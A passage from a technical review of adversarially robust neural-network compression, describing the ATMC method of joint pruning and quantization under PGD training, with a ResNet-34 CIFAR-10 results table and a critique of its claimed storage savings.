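
Satisfying both limits at once is difficult, so ATMC keeps two copies of the weights, one sparse and one quantized, and pulls them together.

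1. PGD attacks the sparse copy on a batch of pictures.
2. A gradient step lowers the sparse copy's loss on those pictures and its distance from the quantized copy. The trainer then sets all but the $k$ largest entries to zero.
3. A clustering step sorts the weights into groups, one of them fixed at zero, and gives every weight its group's average. This becomes the new quantized copy.
4. The trainer adds any remaining disagreement between the copies to a running correction, which strengthens the pull in the next round.

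Gui and colleagues tested ATMC on a ResNet-34 with 21 million parameters, using CIFAR-10 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The figures are accuracy under PGD. The method in the second row also applies the sparsity limit throughout training, but without factorization.

| Method | 0.5% of weights kept | 0.3% kept | 0.1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune, then fine-tune adversarially | 45.69% | 42.47% | 33.98% |
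| Sparsity limit during training | 48.13% | 45.59% | 35.32% |
| ATMC, 32 bits | 48.75% | 46.45% | 36.08% |
| ATMC, 8 bits | 48.10% | 44.86% | 35.29% |

Most of ATMC's lead over the first row comes from pruning during training, and factorization adds less than a point. Going from 32 bits to 8 loses 0.7 to 1.6 points. Learning the 8-bit values along with the other weights helps more when few weights remain. On SVHN, this beat rounding to evenly spaced values after training by 1.0 point with 1% of the weights kept and by 5.0 points with 0.1%. Some of that gain may come from the uneven spacing of the learned values. Gui and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, so the absolute scores are probably too high.

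The claimed fourfold saving from 8-bit weights is also too high, because the size measure leaves out the positions of the nonzero weights. When 0.5% of the weights are kept, the remaining 106,000 or so take 425 kB at 32 bits and 106 kB at 8 bits. Recording their positions adds at least 120 kB at either precision, even with ideal coding and only one matrix per layer, which reduces the saving to about 2.4 times. The microcontroller review shows a similar limit in ordinary compression. Pruning shrank networks 13.6 times on average and quantization 3.9 times, but the two together shrank them only 16 times, compared with the 53 times expected from multiplying the separate savings.

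The benefits to robustness also overlap. PwoA did better with both a teacher and attacked pictures than with the teacher alone, but neither version took the pruned network above the original's 52.61%. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) instead uses joint training to seek a single network that stays robust at several levels of pruning or quantization without retraining, and it reports certified accuracy close to that of uncompressed networks. For most developers, the safest combination is a robust small network rounded to 8 bits. That rounding caused no measurable loss of robustness in tests by Li and colleagues and by Thorsteinsson and colleagues, though neither group tried it on a distilled student.
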